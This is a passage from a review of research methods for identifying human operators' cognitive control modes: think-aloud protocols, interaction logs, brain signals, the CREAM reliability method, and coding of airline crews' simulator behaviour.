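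In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game at four levels of difficulty, over three sessions that represented growing experience. The players rated their control mode and how much spare mental capacity they felt they had. The questionnaires were behaviour-anchored, meaning that the points on the scale described things a person might do. A player can recognise a description of looking a few steps ahead without knowing what "tactical" means. Performance was measured from the game's logs, so it didn't depend on the players' opinions of themselves.

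Players felt they had less spare capacity on harder levels and more as they gained experience. They also reported more planful modes, those towards the strategic end, as they gained experience and when they felt they had more capacity. Planful control was associated with higher scores when the task was complex and players felt they had plenty of capacity. Performance declined when players chose planful modes despite feeling short of capacity.

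This study supports the idea of fit better than the rescheduling experiment does. It has more people, compares each player with themselves across conditions, and finds that planning while feeling stretched goes with worse results. It also agrees with the model's account of why mode changes, because the players' sense of their own capacity statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of difficulty on mode (mediation).

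The mediation result needs some caution because Kim and colleagues varied the difficulty but measured both perceived capacity and control mode through the players' own ratings. A player who felt flustered might have rated both low, and the two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. Perceived capacity is also broader than subjectively available time, since a tired controller may have ten free minutes but no energy to plan.

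The two studies also address different problems. Feigh and colleagues were concerned about people who misjudge how much time they have, while Kim and colleagues show that people do worse when they ignore their own sense of being stretched. A comparison based on felt capacity would miss the first problem. A player who wrongly feels that there is plenty of time, plans carefully and then runs out would report high capacity and a planful mode, and so would be counted as well matched. To catch such cases, a study would have to compare felt time with the time actually available.

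The idea of fit applies to tools as well as people. Feigh (2011), in *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems*, built a prototype for airline operations with designs for different control modes, and experts tried it out. The designs helped people in the modes they were meant for and disrupted their thinking in others. A display that changed with its user's mode would avoid this, but it would need to detect the mode as the user worked, and the mouse and information-seeking records from the 2005 experiment weren't good enough for that. Feigh and colleagues had therefore suggested letting users switch displays themselves, since the students seemed able to identify their own mode. But a person in scrambled control, who would need the simpler display most, would have the least attention free to choose it.

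### How thinking aloud works

When people think aloud, they don't have to sum up a whole task in one answer. In the concurrent version, they say whatever is on their mind as they work, and the experimenter only reminds them to keep talking if they fall silent. In the retrospective version, they work in silence and then report what they were thinking, often while watching a recording of themselves.

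Ericsson and Simon's explanation of why this can work starts from short-term memory, which holds only a handful of items at once. Whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, and they can say it. They distinguish three levels of report:

- Level 1 is saying something already in words, as when an operator reads out a pressure of 36 bar.
- Level 2 is putting something else into words, such as a shape on the display. This takes a little effort but adds nothing new to what the person is thinking about.
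- Level 3 involves extra thinking, because the person has to explain their actions, pick out a certain kind of thought or report something they wouldn't normally notice. Ericsson and Simon's example is a driver who has to name every hazard on the road.

According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report at the first two levels without changing the course of their thoughts, though they may work somewhat more slowly. Reporting at Level 3 can change how they do the task. This is a problem for studies of control, because the most useful questions are at Level 3. If an experimenter keeps asking a gas network operator what her goals are, she may start tracking goals she would otherwise have ignored, and her control may become more strategic. It is safer to let operators mention their goals unprompted, although they may then leave some out.

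Researchers transcribe the recorded speech, cut it into units and give each unit a code. *Educational Research Methods* describes a study of examiners marking exam scripts, in which the researchers divided each examiner's speech by script and by part of the question, then coded each piece by the strategy the examiner was using, such as scanning or scrutinising. Later interviews with the examiners mostly supported the same list of strategies.

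The same procedure would work with Hollnagel's models, but layers would be easier to code than modes. Suppose the driver on her way to the ten o'clock appointment thinks aloud. "Drifting a bit" belongs to tracking, "I'll stay behind this lorry" to regulating, "a quarter of a tank, that'll do" to monitoring, and "I'd rather be late than rush" to targeting. A coder can place each remark in a layer without much context, but can't tell the driver's mode from the remark about the lorry alone. She may be staying behind it because her exit is coming up, which would be tactical, or simply because it is there, which would be opportunistic. To decide, the coder needs the surrounding remarks, and then has to choose how long a stretch of speech to code as one mode.

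The length of the stretch being coded also affects how reliable the codes look. *How Writing Shapes Thinking* used think-aloud reports from people reading and writing. Coders agreed on 84 per cent of individual comments on average, while the reliability of total scores for a whole report was 0.97, because disagreements over single comments partly cancel out in the totals. These disagreements matter less when a study only measures how much of a session an operator spent on each layer, but counting moves from mode to mode, as Stanton and colleagues did, requires good agreement on the individual pieces.

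However, studies that code think-aloud speech with either model seem to be very rare. Researchers who apply the models to speech have mostly analyzed what crew members say to each other while working. This talk requires no extra effort from the crew, but it contains only the thoughts they needed to share.

### Does speaking change the work?

If thinking aloud made operators better or worse at their task, researchers would be measuring control that exists only in the laboratory. Most of the evidence is reassuring. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) carried out a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises. People who simply voiced their thoughts performed no differently from people who worked silently, while those who had to give explanations or other extra information did better. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern three decades earlier.

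Some results differ from the average. *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2015) compared 30 golf putts by each player with and without speech, and found that speaking did not harm performance, even when players had to give explanations. This is mildly encouraging for skilled movements, although golfers choose when to putt, unlike drivers responding to a braking car.

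*Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 studies of people trying out websites, games and other systems. People who thought aloud during the tasks succeeded about as often as those who reported afterwards, but took 0.43 of a standard deviation longer. This delay hardly matters in a usability test, but on a gas network or in a cockpit the process carries on while the person talks, so slower work leaves less time for everything else. According to the model, that could push an operator into a lower mode.

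There is some evidence against this fear. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (2013) found that the effects of thinking aloud were the same with and without time limits. But Hertzum cites studies in which ordinary thinking aloud, with no request for explanations, made people worse at spatial tasks, changed how they braked and accelerated in driving tasks, and altered their perception of time. The effect on perceived time is the most troubling for the contextual control model, because an operator may judge the available time differently when thinking aloud than when silent. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare the two conditions.

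Reporting after a task does not interfere with it, and the reports can be quite accurate. Hertzum describes an eye-tracking study that compared people's later reports with what they had looked at on the screen. About 88 per cent of the screen elements they mentioned matched the record of their eye movements, 9 per cent were out of sequence, and 3 per cent were things they had never looked at. But eye movements can only confirm where someone looked, and a control mode depends on why they acted. People reporting afterwards also know how things turned out, so an operator who made a lucky guess may sincerely describe it as a plan. Hertzum found that people gave more explanations when they reported afterwards, and explanations are the part of a report most likely to be distorted by knowing the outcome.

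### What people leave unsaid

Even a perfect record of speech would cover some kinds of control better than others. With practice, people carry out the steps of a task without attending to them, so the steps never enter short-term memory and people can't report them. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all rearranged in the same way. The solvers picked the solutions that fitted the pattern but didn't report noticing it. In other studies, people handling mechanical puzzles mostly voiced judgments such as "Yep" and "Dammit" and didn't describe their moves.

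Operators who are thinking aloud say little about fast routine work. A skilled driver won't describe the small corrections that keep the car in its lane, so the transcript will show almost no activity at the tracking layer even though she is tracking all the time. If an experimenter makes her describe the corrections, she has to attend to them, and her steering may change.

Thinking aloud can also miss strategic control, because people report what they are attending to at the moment, and a good long-range plan may need attention only when someone makes it and when something threatens it. An operator who planned before the session how to handle the evening peak in demand might talk only about pressures and valves for half an hour, and a coder might call her control tactical or even opportunistic.

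People also tend to stop talking, or leave things out, when a task becomes very demanding. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* lists high mental load and highly automatic activity as two possible reasons for a long silence. These reasons point to nearly opposite states of control. Ericsson and Simon expected people to report less completely on a sudden shift of attention, such as one caused by a loud noise, than on an orderly line of thought. Opportunistic control typically involves reacting to whatever stands out, so think-aloud reports may also miss some of the best evidence for that mode.

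Think-aloud studies will therefore probably overstate tactical control, in which people consciously work through known procedures and short plans that are easy to put into words. The bias may grow as people learn. Kim and colleagues found that players planned more over the course of three sessions, but Ericsson and Simon's account implies that practised players have less to say about each step. A researcher who relied on speech alone could therefore find less evidence of good control even as players' control improved.

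Researchers can recover some of what thinking aloud misses by combining methods. They can play back the recording after the session and ask about the silences, which is less disruptive than interrupting them. Plans are harder to recover this way, because by then the operator knows how they turned out. Researchers can instead ask her to describe her plan before the session and then check whether she follows it. This would capture strategic thinking that she never mentions during the session, but it would also make her form a plan, which she might not have done otherwise.

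## Inferring the control mode from logs, timing, brain signals and working conditions

Ratings, questionnaires and think-aloud reports take time, and most identify the control mode only after the task. Computers already record clicks and keystrokes while people work, and sensors can record bodily signals without anyone having to question them. If researchers could infer the mode from such data, they could follow it minute by minute and perhaps let a display adapt to it. They would need a rule for inferring the mode from the data, and separate evidence of the mode to test the rule.

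### Clicks and costly information

Feigh and colleagues looked for such a rule in their airline rescheduling experiment, where the students' self-ratings could serve as the separate evidence. From a software log of mouse and keyboard input, they calculated the average time between each student's mouse clicks. They also recorded how much information each student fetched from outside the computer, which in a real airline would mean, for example, asking the maintenance department how long a repair will take. This information was useful but not essential, and fetching it took time. Feigh and colleagues took fetching it as a sign of tactical or strategic control, because a student who uses limited time on something optional presumably feels there is time to spare.

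Feigh and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how much each of several measurements helps to predict an outcome, and found that the time between clicks did not help to predict the self-rated mode. The time between clicks also didn't change measurably when the bomb threat disrupted the last run, and it didn't predict which students reported a change of mode. It did help to predict how frustrated the students felt (p = 0.016).

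A pause between clicks is hard to interpret, and a burst of clicks can come from someone carrying out a plan or from someone searching through screens in a panic. Timing would be more informative if researchers measured it from the moment an action became possible, because a long delay after an urgent alarm is harder to explain as careful thought.

The results for outside information are less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The share of outside information that a student used helped predict the mode in one regression, which also included the workload ratings and the time between clicks. The conclusion also lists "information sought" among the factors related to the self-ratings. But in the discussion, Feigh and colleagues state that none of the observable indicators predicted the mode, and they count both the share of outside information and the time limit among those indicators.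 That statement also conflicts with their finding that the time limit affected the self-rated mode (p = 0.008). The summary of the 2005 paper by Feigh and colleagues makes the narrower claim that computer interaction did not correlate with the modes, which is consistent with the time limit finding.

The reported tests should count for more than the sentence in the discussion, so the share of outside information probably was related to the mode. But the time limit may explain that relation. Students with longer limits used more outside information, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.653, or about 43 per cent shared variation). Someone with 18 minutes can fetch more than someone with three, however well they plan. The regression that identified outside information as a predictor didn't include the time limit, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. A comparison among students with the same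 limit would show whether the more strategic ones fetched more.

### Changing the time and watching the strategy

Some researchers instead give people less time and observe how their way of working changes. Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton concluded that time pressure leads to worse control modes, and worse modes to poorer performance. This conclusion is informative only if time pressure, control mode and performance are each measured separately. If a researcher infers scrambled control from a short deadline, the two will always occur together. Inferring it from poor results is circular in the same way. The remaining evidence is people's choice of actions: what they do first, what they drop and how far ahead they prepare.

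Blocks World for Teams, a game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a required order, is well suited to inferring control modes. In *Strategy Selection in Teams*, Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues (2022) had two-person teams play it under different levels of time pressure. The study used the contextual control model to identify a control mode for each team and each member. Both individuals and teams adapted their modes to keep up their performance as the time pressure changed.

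It is worth identifying both the team's mode and each member's, because a team's mode isn't simply the average of its members' modes. Suppose the next blocks on the list are red, blue and green. A player who sees the green block while looking for the red one, and remembers the room, is planning a short way ahead. But if both players do this and then both run for the red block, the pair is not in tactical control, even though each player is. A pair can also be in tactical control when one member is not, as when one player merely follows the other's messages and the pair still works through a sensible plan. Stanton and colleagues' method assigns one mode per minute to a whole team, so it would miss both cases.

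Game logs record the moves that would distinguish these cases, such as which rooms a player entered and whether the player picked up a block before the team needed it. Inferring modes from these moves still requires judgment, because a player who fetches a later block early may be acting strategically or may just have walked past it. Three of the four researchers returned to the subject with two new colleagues in *An Exploratory Study of Contextual Control Modes in Teamwork* (Kannally, Paladugu and colleagues, 2025), and work at this stage does seem exploratory.

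Because people changed modes to maintain performance, the mode is also hard to infer from results alone. If the adaptation succeeds, the score stays level while the mode changes.

### Fuel tanks as a measure of control

Rauffet, Said and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, inferred the control mode from results and then compared it with heart and brain signals. Their participants, 20 male students aged 18 to 21, used MATB-II, a computer simulation of several tasks typical of flying an aircraft.

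The main task was to manage fuel. Two upper tanks drained continuously, as if feeding engines, and the student had to refill them from four other tanks through pumps that sometimes broke down. The instructions were to keep both upper tanks at about 2,500 units, and anything between 2,000 and 3,000 was acceptable. Each student completed three seven-minute sequences. One involved only the fuel task, another added watching dials for abnormal readings, and another added keeping a moving target centred. Every sequence began with three easier minutes, followed by four harder ones in which one pump was out of action for a long time.

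Rauffet and colleagues gave each period a mode according to the fuel levels:

- Strategic: both tanks stayed within the limits, and at least one had a large reserve, with a peak between 2,750 and 3,000.
- Tactical: both tanks stayed within the limits, but neither went above 2,750.
- Opportunistic: at least one tank fell below 2,000, and the student acted before it reached 1,950.
- Scrambled: at least one tank went below 1,950 or above 3,050 before the student acted.

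This rule is precise, and two people applying it to the same log should reach the same answer, which isn't true of most methods based on recordings. It has a small gap because it doesn't cover tanks that peak between 3,000 and 3,050. A larger problem is that it uses how well the student managed the fuel to infer how he chose his actions. A student who forgot to switch off a pump and let a tank drift up to 2,900 counts as strategic, while one who planned carefully but misjudged the breakdown counts as scrambled. A single lapse can also determine the label for a whole period.

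Rauffet and colleagues describe tactical control as the most efficient mode, partly because it goes with satisfactory performance. Their rule guarantees this link, because a student whose tanks went outside the limits could not be classified as being in tactical control.

### What happened when the pump broke

The table shows how the modes changed from the easier period to the harder one. It covers 56 pairs of periods, up to three for each student.

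| Mode in the easier period | Then scrambled | Then opportunistic | Then tactical | Then strategic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Opportunistic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tactical | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| Strategic | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 3 | 28 | 56 |

Tactical control fell from 26 cases to 3, while strategic control rose slightly from 23 to 28. Rauffet and colleagues conclude that tactical control is unstable when a task becomes more complex, but part of the drop may come from the coding rule. A period counted as tactical only if both tanks stayed between 2,000 and 2,750 throughout, and a long pump failure makes the levels swing, which can push a tank out of that band. A level above the band shifts the label to strategic and a level below it shifts the label to a lower mode, even if the student's way of choosing actions hasn't changed.

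Rauffet and colleagues also conclude, in agreement with Stanton and colleagues, that people move through the modes in order. Their table supports this only weakly. Of the 30 mode changes, 9 skipped at least one mode, and 3 of those went from strategic to scrambled control. Stanton and colleagues saw only 5 skips in 280 moves, and none between those two extremes. The difference probably comes more from the measurement than from the people, because Rauffet and colleagues compared whole periods of several minutes.

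Adding a second task didn't lower the students' control modes, but the rule for assigning modes considered only fuel. A student who kept his tanks in order by ignoring the moving target would still have been assigned a good mode. Rauffet and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### What the blood-flow signal could detect

Rauffet and colleagues recorded brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy. A band on the forehead shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so researchers can estimate changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated blood in the front part of the brain. A more active area usually has more oxygenated blood and less deoxygenated blood. Rauffet and colleagues used eight measuring points and also recorded heart rate variability, the variation in the time between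 heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental workload rises.

Oxygenated blood was lower in tactical control than in the other three modes at all seven measuring points with reported results. The paper describes the difference as significant throughout, but by its own figures 18 of the 21 comparisons reach the usual threshold of 0.05, which is still a fairly consistent pattern. Deoxygenated blood showed no significant differences, so only half of the usual sign of brain activity appeared. Heart rate variability varied with task difficulty, not with control mode.

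They interpret the low level in tactical control as low mental strain. Task difficulty is hard to exclude as another explanation, because 26 of the 29 tactical periods came from the easier part of a sequence, which always came first. Their statistical procedure included difficulty as an alternative and selected control mode at these measuring points, but with only three tactical periods in the harder part, it had little data for separating the two.

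Suppose the difference is real. The signal would still be a poor way to identify an operator's mode, for reasons that the published estimates make clear:

- It separates tactical control from everything else. The levels for scrambled, opportunistic and strategic control overlap, so a rise could mean that the operator is panicking or that she is planning further ahead.
- People differ far more from each other than one person differs between modes. At one measuring point, the typical spread between students was about 6.8 units, while the modes differed from tactical control by 0.6 to 1.1 units. A device would need a baseline for each operator.
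- At most of the measuring points, the difference between modes was about as large as the ordinary variation within one person, so a device that classified single periods would often be wrong.

Rauffet and colleagues measured average differences between periods that they had already coded from the fuel levels. For future work, they propose detecting a mode from the brain signal and using it to trigger help for the operator, but they didn't build or test a device that does this.

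The proposed assistance would keep operators in tactical control, because that mode combined acceptable results with low strain. But when the pump broke, students who had been in tactical control kept both tanks within the limits in 12 of 26 cases, compared with 19 of 23 for students who had been in strategic control. Periods were labelled strategic because of their reserve, which also keeps a tank from running low during a breakdown. Assistance that moved operators from strategic to tactical control might therefore save them some effort but leave them less prepared for the next failure. The strategic students may also just have been better at the game, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the reserve.

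### Predicting a mode from working conditions

In the basic version of the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM; Hollnagel, 1998), an analyst rates nine working conditions and uses the ratings to infer a control mode. CREAM doesn't require any record of what operators do. It belongs to human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task.

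Each rating means that the condition improves reliability, reduces it or makes no significant difference. The analyst counts how many conditions improve it and how many reduce it. The two counts give a position on a chart, which Hollnagel divided into four regions, one for each mode. The position is in the strategic region when many conditions improve reliability and in the scrambled region when many reduce it.

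In an invented example, an experienced night crew in a gas control room faces several faults at once, and the written procedures don't cover the combination.

| Condition | Possible ratings, best to worst | Rating for the night shift | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient, efficient, inefficient, deficient | Efficient | None |
| Working conditions | Advantageous, compatible, incompatible | Compatible | None |
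| Interface and operational support | Supportive, adequate, tolerable, inappropriate | Adequate | None |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate, acceptable, inappropriate | Inappropriate | Reduced |
| Simultaneous goals | Fewer than capacity, matching capacity, more than capacity | More than capacity | Reduced |
| Available time | Adequate, temporarily inadequate, continuously inadequate | Continuously inadequate | Reduced |
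| Time of day | Day, night | Night | Reduced |
| Training and experience | Adequate with high experience, adequate with limited experience, inadequate | Adequate with high experience | Improved |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient, efficient, inefficient, deficient | Efficient | None |

Four conditions reduce reliability and one improves it. Hollnagel added a step to account for dependence between the conditions. A neutral rating for working conditions, goals, time or collaboration can change if most of the conditions that influence it reduce reliability, or if most improve it. No rating changes here, so the counts stay at four and one, which fall in the opportunistic region of the chart.

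Each mode has a range for the probability that the operator performs an action wrongly. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), which applies CREAM to people who examine radiographs in the French nuclear industry, reproduces Hollnagel's ranges. They are 0.00005 to 0.01 for strategic control, 0.001 to 0.1 for tactical, 0.01 to 0.5 for opportunistic and 0.1 to 1 for scrambled, though some versions of the table start the strategic range at 0.000005. The night shift therefore has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 2 chance of getting an action wrong.

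If the same crew works on a quiet day with acceptable procedures, a manageable number of goals and enough time, two conditions (time and experience) improve reliability and none reduces it. This gives tactical control and an error probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The ranges for the two shifts overlap between 0.01 and 0.1, so an observed error rate of 0.05 would fit either mode. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* describes the basic version as a first screening of tasks. Wide ranges are acceptable for that purpose, but they mean that knowing the mode adds little to the estimate.

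The count also gives every condition the same weight, although the contextual control model treats subjectively available time as the main influence on the control mode. If the night shift had enough time to avoid any penalty but worked in an environment rated incompatible because of poor lighting and constant noise, CREAM would still count four reducing conditions and predict opportunistic control. According to the model, control should be much worse on the shift that is short of time than on this one.

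### When the analyst isn't sure of the conditions

An analyst often can't say with confidence whether a procedure is "acceptable" or "inappropriate", but the basic version of CREAM requires choosing one. *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM* (Kim, Seong and Hollnagel, 2006) replaces the fixed rule with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities and calculates how uncertainty about some affects the others.

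If the analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the night shift's procedures are inappropriate and a 30 per cent chance that they are acceptable, the calculation can give 70 per cent of the weight to the mode for four reducing conditions and 30 per cent to the mode for three. If both counts fall in the same region of the chart, the analyst's doubt does not affect the result. If a boundary separates them, the result is a 70 per cent probability of one mode and 30 per cent of the other. With several uncertain conditions, the network combines the possible counts in the same way.

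This is a clear improvement for an analyst with incomplete information. A result of 70 per cent for a mode reflects uncertainty about the conditions, not the share of the shift that the crew will spend in that mode. Kim, Seong and Hollnagel describe their network as an extension of the fixed rule, so it can't correct any misplaced boundaries in the chart.

Bedford and Bayley (2008) tested how much CREAM's results depend on the analyst's choices. They varied the ratings of the conditions and compared the basic version with the extended one, in which the analyst starts from a standard probability for each type of failure and adjusts it for the conditions. The basic version's probability ranges for the modes were too narrow to agree with the extended version. This is a serious mismatch, because the ranges span a factor of ten or more. Bedford and Bayley also discuss how hard it is to interpret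 the categories when applying CREAM, as it is when coding modes from video.

### What a CREAM mode can and can't stand for

CREAM predicts a control mode from nine working conditions, without observing the crew's behavior. Two crews who face the same conditions therefore get the same mode, even if one plans calmly and the other panics. CREAM also predicts one mode for the whole task, so it misses a crew that loses control for two minutes and recovers. A researcher could use CREAM to select conditions likely to produce different modes, then check by other means which modes people used. Using the CREAM mode as the study's outcome would only measure the conditions again.

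The best-known test of CREAM's predictions is *Error mode prediction* (Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee, 1999), which used the method to predict which erroneous actions operators would make with different types of alarm system. The predictions were correct in over 70 per cent of cases. The "error modes" in the title are ways in which an action can go wrong, not the four control modes. How good 70 per cent is depends on how varied the errors were, since always predicting the most common kind of error would do well if most errors were of that kind. Even perfect predictions would not show that the operators had been in the control mode that the nine conditions implied.

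CREAM has remained in use, especially in nuclear work. *Human Error Prediction and Countermeasures based on CREAM* (Kim, Kim and Jo) applied it to the loading and storage of spent nuclear fuel, and *A Comparison of Two Cognition-driven Human Reliability Analysis Processes* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2014) compared it with a newer method called IDHEAS. Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, wrote in a 2012 disclaimer that he considered it obsolete because it focuses on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, looks only at the humans in the system, and indirectly supports the idea of "human error".

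His objection that CREAM covers only the humans matters most for measurement. CREAM rates the interface and the organisation, but only as influences on a person who may fail, whereas the contextual control model assigns the mode to people and machines together. None of CREAM's nine conditions specifically covers how well an autopilot handles a fault.

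## Coding flight crews' activity into control layers

Coding activity into control layers starts from what the crew and its automation do, rather than from the crew's working conditions, as CREAM does. Researchers record people and machines at work, split the record into single remarks and actions, and assign each one to a layer. Woltjer and colleagues have taken this method furthest, coding the activity of airline crews who faced unexpected failures in a flight simulator. Their 2026 article draws on two experiments done about a decade earlier as part of Man4Gen, a European research project on how pilots cope when highly automated airliners surprise them. Field, Woltjer and colleagues (2015) had already reported on the first experiment in *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events*.

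### Two flights with a series of failures

Both experiments used a research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre that can imitate different airliners. The crews were working airline pilots, usually a captain and a first officer from the same airline. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747-400 scenario and ten flew an Airbus A330 scenario, though the A330 tables list only nine.

The 747 flight began near the end of a long-haul trip. On the final approach, the wind rose and shifted, and poor visibility forced every crew into a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The autopilot then stopped following the heading the pilots had selected, so they had to notice the fault and steer by hand. During the climb, birds struck the aircraft, knocking out engine 1 and damaging engines 3 and 4, which surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust. The pilots then had to manage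 the engines while planning a second approach. They could land quickly, or stabilise the aircraft and work out the problem first.

The A330 left Amsterdam heading south, past a line of storms moving towards the airport. After about nine minutes the oil in engine 2 began to overheat, and if the crew did nothing for two minutes, they got a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then struck, causing a fault in the thrust lever of engine 1 and making the autothrust, which adjusts engine power automatically, work in some modes and cut out in others. The scenario's designers invented this autothrust failure, so no manual described it.

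The crew then had to choose where to land. Amsterdam, where they had taken off, was the better choice operationally, but it would probably close soon and would have strong crosswinds. Brussels and other nearby airports had better weather. *Simulating the Unexpected* (Niedermeier, Buch and colleagues, 2018) describes how the scenario's designers began with the effect they wanted on the crew, such as an ambiguous decision, and then chose failures to produce it. This method suits research on control, because a failure with one correct checklist would leave little variation to code.

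### From cockpit talk to layers

The researchers transcribed what the pilots said and did from video and audio recordings. They then defined each layer by the cockpit activities that counted towards it. Three raters developed the coding scheme on the recordings of two crews, revised it until they agreed, and applied it to the rest. For each crew they plotted the coded activities on a chart, with time along the bottom and the layers stacked vertically, and searched the charts for patterns.

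For the A330, the researchers transcribed and coded the recordings in ELAN, an annotation program that shows how long each remark lasted and how it overlapped with activity on other layers. They also sorted the activities into twelve colour-coded types, so that a chart could show what a crew was doing on a layer as well as when.

| Layer (747) | Layer (A330) | Examples from the 747 scheme | Examples from the A330 scheme |
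|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Goal setting | Considering another runway or airport; anticipating the risks of an approach with damaged engines | Choosing where to land; deciding which engine to troubleshoot |
| Monitoring | Planning | Discussing the route; getting weather reports; deciding whether a pilot or the autopilot does a task | Making alternative plans; telling air traffic control what the crew intends |
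| Regulating | Regulating (task execution) | Setting a heading or speed for the autopilot to hold; following a procedure | Restarting an engine; telling the other pilot to lower the landing gear |
| Tracking | Tracking (action execution) | The autopilot moving the control surfaces; a pilot moving the thrust levers | Switching a generator off; watching the engine's oil temperature |

In a cockpit, too, a single decision can pass through every layer. For example, a crew might decide to return to Amsterdam (goal setting), agree a route with air traffic control (planning) and select the first heading (regulating), after which the autopilot turns the aircraft (tracking). The A330 scheme had separate categories for exchanges between layers, such as a task passed down from planning to regulating.

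Woltjer and colleagues renamed the targeting and monitoring layers to bring them closer to the language of airline operations. "Monitoring" was particularly awkward because one of the two pilots has the title "pilot monitoring", but much of what that pilot watches, such as the current speed and altitude, belongs to the tracking layer. "Planning" is a clearer name for looking ahead along the route.

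Some similar-sounding remarks belong to different layers. In the 747 scheme, an air traffic controller's clearance for a route counts as monitoring, while an instruction to turn now counts as regulating. A coder therefore has to know what each remark means for the flight, and Woltjer and colleagues say that useful coding needs considerable knowledge of aircraft and operations. Rankin, Ekström and colleagues (2015) write in *Final report of research methods and results*, the project's own account, that developing the scheme was laborious and rather difficult at first, but that coding went quickly once the raters had agreed on the scheme.

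Talk is a good source of data in cockpits. Pilots have to brief each other, read checklists aloud, call out values and speak to controllers, so they voice many plans that a lone operator would keep to herself. But a talkative crew will produce more codes than a quiet crew doing the same work.

The scheme also codes the automation's activity, as the theory requires, but in practice little of it seems to be recorded. For a whole A330 flight, the raters recorded between 4 and 25 tracking activities per crew. An autopilot adjusts the controls continuously, so these counts can include only a few of its adjustments, and they probably consist mostly of moments when a pilot touched or mentioned something. The counts are useful for comparing crews on the upper layers, but they are a poor measure of how much tracking took place.

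### What the expert scores count

To check whether the codes were related to how well the crews flew, Woltjer and colleagues compared them with expert scores. Three industry experts had a list of decisions and actions they wanted to see at particular moments, and marked each as done or not done. A crew's score was the percentage of the list it completed.

Seven items covered managing the engines on the 747, including pulling back the thrust levers of the affected engines, saying aloud that the engines were surging, and running the right checklists. Eight covered the second approach, including reviewing the aircraft's condition, not landing with a tailwind, and completing the landing checklist. With lists this short, one item moves a score by 12 to 14 percentage points. Every item has the same weight, so a crew loses as much for not announcing the surge as for running the engines hard enough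 to cause it.

Woltjer and colleagues treat the scores as the best approximation available, but object that counting expected actions compares a crew with the experts' idea of the work and doesn't explain why the crew acted as it did. Mohrmann and Field (2017), in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, used the same method for a near-identical version of the A330 scenario, with 14 crews and 30 items. They noted that no crew can score 100 per cent, because some items belong to alternative ways of solving the problem, so they used the scores only to rank crews. One of them did the scoring, and a serving instructor checked it.

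Their results also suggest that the total combines several abilities. Crews with higher totals tended to do better at handling each engine and choosing a route. Scores for communicating with people outside the cockpit were almost unrelated to the total (correlation of −0.12).

Talk affects the expert scores as well as the codes. Several scoring items require the pilots to "verbalize", "discuss" or brief something. A crew that thinks aloud will collect more of these points and also give the raters more evidence of planning, so some of the agreement between the two measures may come from how much the crews talk. Woltjer and colleagues say they carried out the two analyses independently, but Joris Field, one of the two people who assigned the control modes, led the 2016 paper that Mohrmann and Field cite for the scoring method.

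### Control modes on the 747

Woltjer and colleagues chose nine of the twelve 747 crews for deeper analysis, five from around the lower end of the expert scores and four from around the upper end. They summarised each crew's layer chart in a short label and assigned the crew a control mode, relying mainly on Hollnagel's criteria other than the number of goals.

| Crew | Mode, managing engines | Expert score | Mode, second approach | Expert score |
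|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Between scrambled and opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Between tactical and strategic | 71% | Between strategic and tactical | 75% |
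| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical to strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crews with higher modes generally had higher scores. For the engines, crew 6 had the highest score and the second-highest mode, after crew 10, while crew 12 was at or near the bottom for both activities. The match was looser among the crews in between. Crews 8 and 10 both scored 57 per cent for managing the engines, although crew 8 was in opportunistic control and crew 10 in mostly strategic control. Crew 2 had the same mode for both activities but scored 29 per cent on one and 63 per cent on the other.

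To plot the relation, Woltjer and colleagues turned the modes into numbers, from 1 for scrambled to 4 for strategic, with fractions for mixed modes. They ran no statistical test, because they didn't consider the two measures comparable interval scales, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. That is a good reason to avoid some tests, but not a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the crews. A rough calculation from the published modes and scores gives about 0.7 for the engines and 0.9 for the second approach, where 1 would mean that the two orders match perfectly. These values are probably too high for crews in general, because the selection left out the three crews between the clearly good and the clearly poor, and average crews are harder to put in order.

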